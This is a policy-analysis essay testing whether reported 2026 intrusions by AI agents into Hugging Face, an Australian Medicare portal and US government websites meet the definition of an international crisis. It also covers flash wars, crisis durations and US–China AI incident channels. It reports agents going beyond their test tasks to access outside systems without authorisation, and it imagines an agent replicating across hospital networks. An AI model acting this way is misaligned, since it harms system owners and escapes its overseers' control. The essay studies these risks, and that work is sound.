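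More cases are likely to surface. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, including governments and universities, and planned to notify more as its review continued. The company generally withholds the names of the organisations it warns. The table omits intrusions that nobody has found yet, and their lags are still growing, so the known lags are probably shorter than those of intrusions overall.

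In the latest incident, in late November, a cyberattack locked British claimants out of the Department for Work and Pensions' online systems for benefits and pensions. Within about a week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told parliament that AI had enabled the attack and had ordered an urgent investigation, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest, *Early Edition* (2026). Burnham also said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An attack that stops a public service is hard to overlook, whereas the agents in the earlier cases sought information and left the sites running. But "enabled by AI" could mean that criminals or a foreign state used AI as a tool, which would make this an ordinary cyberattack carried out faster.

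### Which governments talked to each other

Albanese was the first leader known to have raised one of these intrusions before other governments, at the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). He described it in a speech there, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). That was 97 days after the intrusion and two weeks after OpenAI's email. This was a speech rather than a negotiation between governments, and Albanese directed his complaint at a company. He told reporters that Australia had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

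The talks that followed were also with the company. OpenAI promised to give the affected agencies technical help and to set up an Australian task force with independent experts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was due to appear before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October (News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026)). The government set up its own task force, ordered a rapid review and began preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. The US government could add little in the short run, since OpenAI held the records of the agent's actions and could change how it tested its models.

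Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in the same week as Albanese's speech, and Trump agreed to share information on its dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). This was about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But the agreement was general, and China was neither the source nor a known victim of any incident in the table. It would therefore be misleading to count the talks as the diplomatic response to Hugging Face and use their date as that incident's final date.

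### Would ICB have counted any of them?

The next table compares each incident with ICB's three conditions for a foreign policy crisis. The entries are judgements based on leaders' public statements, because their diaries and memoirs will not be available for years.

| Incident | Threat to basic values | Finite time to respond | Military hostilities likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | No | No | No |
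| Medicare portal | Arguable | No | No |
| Anthropic's tests | No | No | No |
| US government websites | No | No | No |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Plausible | Plausible | No sign of it |

None of the incidents met the third condition, because no leader spoke as though fighting might follow. In the Medicare case, OpenAI, the company responsible, is based in the United States, Australia's main military ally. Within a week of the announcement, Albanese called the company constructive and open in its dealings with the government (Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026)).

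The first two conditions are less clear-cut for Australia. Albanese called the breach unacceptable, and a government might well regard control of its own systems as a basic value. But the portal held only aggregate figures, and his defence minister, Richard Marles, stressed that it contained no medical histories or bank details. The threat also had no deadline. The intrusion was three months old, and the only time pressure that worried Canberra's staff came from OpenAI's publicity schedule.

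The American cases do not meet ICB's threat condition, which depends on what a country's top decision-makers perceive. Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI of his "serious alarm", but he is not one of those decision-makers. Trump said fears about AI were overblown. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, insisted companies are liable for what they build, which treats the Hugging Face attack as a legal matter. That attack also involved no second state, as both companies are American. It could at most have been a one-sided crisis for the United States, if its leaders had blamed a foreign power.

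According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its models had acted only to solve the test they had been set. But even a harmless act by an AI agent could begin a crisis, as Able Archer did, if a government mistook it for an enemy attack.

The Australian government was unlikely to make that mistake because the first message about the portal came from OpenAI, which named the culprit and offered help. Officials therefore never had to guess who the intruder was. Hugging Face had to guess for four to seven days, but it was a private company with no armed forces to put on alert.

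In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that if the attacker had been a Chinese company's model, "this would be an international crisis". In everyday language he is probably right, given how the American and Chinese governments regard each other. Under ICB's rules, a Chinese model would have added the missing second state and perhaps a perceived threat. That alone would not have made fighting likely, since governments have blamed foreign states for many hacks without expecting a war. If American leaders had perceived a threat and felt pressed for time, the episode would have counted as a near crisis.

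## Would an AI emergency fall outside the historical range?

The AI incidents of 2026 did not lead any government to expect a war, so arguments about whether an AI emergency would move faster than past crises are still hypothetical. "Faster" can mean that the harm takes minutes, that leaders have only minutes to decide, or that the dispute between governments lasts only minutes. Harm within minutes is fairly likely, and it has happened many times without AI. Decisions within minutes are hard to compare with past crises because the ICB dataset records time in whole days. Only a dispute lasting minutes would put an AI emergency outside the recorded range of crisis durations, and the people who worry most about speed rarely predict one.

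### The flash-war argument

The best-known version of this worry comes from Paul Scharre, who worked at the Pentagon and is now at the Center for a New American Security. In a 2018 article for Foreign Policy, he warned of a "flash war", a conflict between automated weapons that escalates too quickly for people to control. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs drove American share prices down and up again within minutes. Regulators have since introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a share if its price moves too fast, but Scharre argued that battlefields have nothing similar.

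The argument has four steps:

1. Automated weapons react faster than people can.
2. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so both come under pressure to stop waiting.
3. Each side's weapons react to the other's, and the reactions can grow.
4. Nobody has the power to stop both sides at once.

Scharre repeated the idea in a later podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, stresses the second step in her notes on the episode, writing that military leaders may not want to remove people from decisions but fear losing to an opponent with faster, though worse, machines.

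The third step depends on how strongly each side replies. Suppose, as an invented example, that two automated defence systems face each other and each answers every incoming shot with two of its own, ten seconds later. One stray shot brings 2 in reply, then 4, then 8. The tenth reply, 100 seconds after the stray shot, is 1,024 shots. If each system fires back less than it receives, the exchange dies out just as quickly. In general, if one side answers each shot with *r*₁ shots and the other with *r*₂, the exchange grows only if

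*r*₁ × *r*₂ > 1

The faster weapons act, the more happens before a person can step in, but speed alone does not make an exchange escalate. The flash-war argument therefore assumes both fast weapons and rules that make them hit back harder.

### What the flash crash showed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes. In their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the American regulators of futures and shares, the CFTC and SEC, traced the crash to one order. An investor wanted to protect its shareholdings by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

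The program began selling at 2.32 p.m. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster, although few investors wanted to keep the contracts. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes after 2.41. At 2.45 and 28 seconds an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

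The program kept selling until 2.51. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, an account of the first inquiry, had already given that time. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m., and the Dow ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The crash is good evidence for the third step of Scharre's argument, because programs that were not designed to work together formed a loop that no one intended. It is weaker evidence about war. The exchange could halt all trading in the contract at once, but no authority can halt two armies that way. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone. However, commanders can limit in advance how many shots a weapon may fire, and the programs had no limit on how fast they could trade.

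Explaining the crash took far longer than the crash itself. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the preliminary findings to 18 May, 12 days after the crash, and the full findings to 30 September, 147 days after it. In April 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market that day. The regulators' report had not identified such manipulation as a cause. The curve fitted earlier to two-sided ICB crises implies that 73 per cent would have ended within 147 days. Investigators of a clash between automated weapons would also lack the other side's records, so leaders would probably choose a response before they knew what had gone wrong.

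### Evidence from theory and a wargame

No two states have fought a war with forces that mostly act without people, so the rest of the argument relies on reasoning and simulation. *When Speed Kills* (2019), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, uses deterrence theory and military history to examine how autonomous weapons might affect stability. A government that expects to lose very quickly has a reason to attack first or to leave that decision to its weapons. This can make a crisis more dangerous before any weapon has fired. The reasoning depends on autonomous weapons working well enough to make a quick defeat believable. Leaders who doubt their own systems might instead become more cautious.

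Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, tested similar ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve, much as governments put forces on alert. This second result fits the flash-war argument less well, because people were still choosing the settings as the conflict developed. One game cannot show how often such escalation would occur, and its rules, not real weapons, determined how fast the machines reacted.

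More recent writers disagree about how far machines have already replaced people in these decisions. An article from Scharre's think tank, CNAS (2022), warned that weapons on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. It also noted that the United States and China both require a human decision to use nuclear weapons, while some ships have defences that can fire without one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers a reply to the speed argument, even for nuclear forces. Its list of lower-risk uses of AI includes those that leave time for human review and that operators can isolate if they fail. That reply works as long as governments choose those uses, but the second step of Scharre's argument is a reason to think they might not.

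The United States and China may agree that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed on this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking.

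### Why the dispute would probably still take weeks

Many acts that set off international confrontations were over very quickly. The table gives five examples. The first predates the ICB data, and the fourth and fifth use publicly known dates instead of ICB's.

| Triggering act | Length of the act | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assassination of Franz Ferdinand, 1914 | Seconds | 25 days to the ultimatum, 30 to the first declaration of war |
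| Kennedy's speech on Cuba, 1962 (the Soviet trigger) | About 18 minutes | 29 days until the blockade ended |
| Seizure of the *Pueblo*, 1968 | A few hours | 11 months until North Korea freed the crew |
| Collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter, 2001 | Seconds | 11 days until China freed the crew, 93 until it returned the aircraft |
| Shooting near Pahalgam, 2025 | Less than an hour | 15 days until India's strike, 18 to 38 in all |

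These cases show that a brief act can lead to a long dispute, but not how often, because ICB has no variable for the length of the triggering act. A researcher could get a minimum by counting the crises triggered by verbal acts, since nearly all such acts take less than a day. The Libyan airliner crisis of 1973 is a counterexample, because the crisis ended when the triggering event did.

The disputes were slow because governments then had to find out who was responsible, consult allies, move forces and agree on terms. In the Indian case the gunmen had left long before the government chose its response. An automated error can also pass without any crisis. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and destroyed it, killing both crew, but Britain was an ally and did not suspect an attack.

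Someone who believes in flash wars could reasonably reply that people made the second move in all five cases. If machines make the second through tenth moves within 100 seconds, the first human decision comes after far more damage. A government that has lost a fleet instead of a patrol boat may not feel able to wait two weeks. AI tools could also speed up slow work such as analysing intelligence and drafting options, and leaders who can decide quickly may feel pressure to do so.

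The first part of this answer seems right, but it concerns the event's severity and the pressure on leaders. After the weapons run out of ammunition or reach the limits of their orders, two governments would still have to decide whether to keep fighting. An ICB crisis ends when leaders' fear subsides, and better software would not necessarily make leaders trust each other sooner. A dispute could end in minutes if one side lost the ability to resist or if both governments ceased to function. That would require machines with access to nuclear weapons or comparable power, a much stronger assumption than fast drones.

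The slow view also has a difficulty, because governments can set the pace after an event only if the event has stopped. An AI system that is still spreading through computer networks or still attacking would continue while diplomats consult their capitals, and there may be no government that can make it stop. The adversaries in ICB crises are states by definition, so the dataset has plenty of evidence about bargaining with governments but none about dealing with such a system.

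### Comparing the same kind of time span

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the length of an event with the length of a crisis. A 20-minute clash between drones is about 5,000 times shorter than the median ICB crisis of 70 days. But the assassination in Sarajevo was even shorter, and the July 1914 crisis that followed it lasted weeks. The next table matches each claim about AI with the relevant part of the historical record.

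| Claim about an AI emergency | What to compare it with | What the record contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harm is over in minutes | The triggering act | Many acts that took seconds or hours |
| Leaders have minutes to decide | Response time | Responses on day 1, with no finer division |
| The dispute is over in minutes | Crisis duration | A median of 70 days and a minimum of 2 in the two-sided sample |

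On the first line, an AI emergency would be inside the historical range for speed, although it might do more harm in the same time. On the second, we can't tell from the data, which don't include the false missile warnings, the best-documented decisions made within a few minutes. The record does include some very short deadlines, such as the few hours that Hitler gave Hácha in 1939. On the third line, a dispute lasting minutes would be outside the range of the two-sided crises.

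### Three hypothetical emergencies

The following scenarios are invented. Their purpose is to show how the three comparisons work on cases of the kind that Liao finds missing.

| Hypothetical emergency | Event | Time for the first decision | Dispute between governments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated ships exchange fire | One hour | None during the event, then days | Probably weeks |
| An AI agent copies itself across borders | One week | Hours | Weeks or months |
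| One state suspects another of building a dangerous model | Months, with no harm yet | Days or weeks | Months, perhaps years |

In one hypothetical case, two states' uncrewed ships open fire on each other near a disputed reef. Within an hour they have sunk two crewed vessels and killed 60 sailors, though neither government ordered it. The flash-war argument is right about this stage, because no leader could have intervened in time. The governments then face a decision like India's after Pahalgam, which is whether to retaliate. Each must judge whether the other planned the attack, and the flash crash suggests that a reliable answer would take weeks or months. If the dispute then behaved like other two-sided ICB crises, it would have about a 76 per cent chance of lasting more than 30 days. But leaders might retaliate on the first day, as attacked states often do, and start a war.

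In one hypothetical emergency, an AI agent copies itself into hospital and port computers in a dozen countries. It starts on 100 machines, and that number doubles every 12 hours for a week, until the governments cut it off together.

| Days before they act | Machines affected |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 |
| 4 | 25,600 |
| 7 | about 1.6 million |

Kennedy took four days to choose the blockade of Cuba in 1962, and that time was well spent. Here, if the damage quadruples with each day of delay, as assumed, acting after four days would leave 64 times as many machines affected as acting after one. The response would therefore have to be among the fastest in the ICB data, although the event lasts longer than most triggering acts. A real agent would spread more slowly as it ran out of vulnerable machines. If nobody expected fighting, the dispute over blame would be at most a near crisis, and the median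 near crisis lasted 108 days.

In one scenario, a state's intelligence agencies spend four months gathering evidence that a laboratory in a rival state has trained a model that can break into military networks. The rival denies it. This resembles the discovery of the Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos or the missiles in Cuba, where a government found a threat before anyone had used it. The United States responded on day 10 in the Cienfuegos case and on day 5 in the missile crisis.

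This dispute would probably last longer than the Cuban missile crisis because a state that promises to delete a model can keep a copy, whereas American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving Cuba on ships. On the related question of AI in nuclear forces, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that even highly intrusive inspections would leave daunting verification problems. Leaders would need to act quickly only if the suspected model were about to become much more dangerous, which would give them a deadline like the one Kennedy faced before the missile sites were finished.

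### What 512 crises can rule out

A long record is sometimes useful for what it does not contain. Suppose that a feature occurs in a share *p* of all crises and that the crises are independent of one another. The chance that none of *n* crises has the feature is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of seeing none is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 512 crises the result is 3 ÷ 512, or about 0.6 per cent. If no ICB crisis had some feature, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true frequency is below that.

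The bound of 0.6 per cent still allows one such crisis in 171, or one every 35 years at ICB's rate of about five crises a year. Crises between the same rivals are also not independent. If the 512 cases carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, the bound rises to 1.5 per cent.

The rule also applies to durations. None of Chiba and Johnson's 255 two-sided crises lasted less than two days, so the share of such crises that do is probably below 3 ÷ 255, or 1.2 per cent. The next ordinary crisis between two alarmed governments is therefore very unlikely to end within an afternoon.

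All of this assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the recorded ones, which the two sides dispute. An analyst in July 1945 could have looked back over about a hundred ICB crises since 1918 and found none that involved a state with nuclear weapons. The rule would have put the frequency of such crises below about 3 per cent. Within five years the United States had taken part, as a nuclear-armed state, in crises over Iran, Turkey, Berlin and Korea. The estimate was calculated correctly, but it did not hold because the conditions that produced the earlier crises had changed.

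Nuclear weapons changed who took part in crises and what was at stake, yet the crises of 1946 to 2001 still lasted from days to years. This is a modest reason to expect that AI would not change how long crises last, because it concerns only one technology, and nuclear weapons remained under human control.

A feature's absence is also uninformative if the coders would not have recorded it, as with the false missile warnings. The count gives no estimate of how long crises started by AI systems last, because ICB has recorded none.

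### Hotlines, agreed procedures and the US–China channel

An exchange of fire that lasts 100 seconds is too short for a telephone line to help, but procedures agreed in advance can, because nobody has to talk during the event. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such an agreement in 1972 on how their warships and aircraft should behave near one another. For automated weapons, the equivalent might be a minimum distance, or a limit on the number of shots a system may fire before a person must approve more.

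Governments may struggle to verify each other's software, but each could adopt such a limit alone. In the model of the two defence systems, the exchange grows only if *r*₁ × *r*₂ is greater than 1. If one side's system stops after five shots, the exchange stops growing whatever the other side's system does. However, the side with the limit may then take fire without replying, and a navy would give that as its reason for refusing.

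Hotlines suit decisions that take hours or days. A 2024 article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, proposed an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing. In one of its scenarios, an American swarm drone malfunctions in the South China Sea and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the drone's behavior is unintended. In another, a laboratory in a third country loses control of an advanced system, and the two governments "may have only minutes" to act. That would be enough time for a warning but hardly for a negotiation, and a text link like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow would be a poor fit.

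A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. After the 2001 collision, American diplomats waited about half a day to speak to a senior Chinese official. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for making contact a habit before an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled on the two countries' talks on safety at sea, which have lasted because the meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. Such a forum would help most in disputes that leave months to talk, like the one over a suspected model.

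Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel at their Washington summit in September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and another exchange by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

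A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, dated the next AI dialogue to 27 November. No account of its results seems to have appeared by early December. On the public evidence, the two sides had agreed to the channel, but it was not yet working.

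The military talks are further along in some respects. Defence officials from both countries met on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group discussed unsafe encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. That memorandum may matter more than the AI channel in a clash between automated ships.

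EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice, so one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. The threshold is hard to set. If every intrusion by an AI agent counted, OpenAI's notices to dozens of organisations in 2026 would have crowded the channel with minor cases. But a government that was told only about deaths or serious damage would hear nothing during the first day of a spreading attack, when acting would help most. One solution is to send early warnings about any incident that is still growing and report finished ones later, in batches.

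Even a well-staffed channel depends on governments knowing what has happened. Logogram's proposal *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which predates the agreement, identified gaps in the existing hotlines' speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Governments may also not learn of incidents at their own companies. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that the White House accord signed in September sets no reporting deadlines. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI companies, and no single body specialises in AI safety.

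If OpenAI had been Chinese, or the victim had been in China, this gap would have made the channel between capitals almost irrelevant to the Medicare intrusion. Even if the channel could deliver a message in one minute, officials would still have had to wait 83 days for the company's email.
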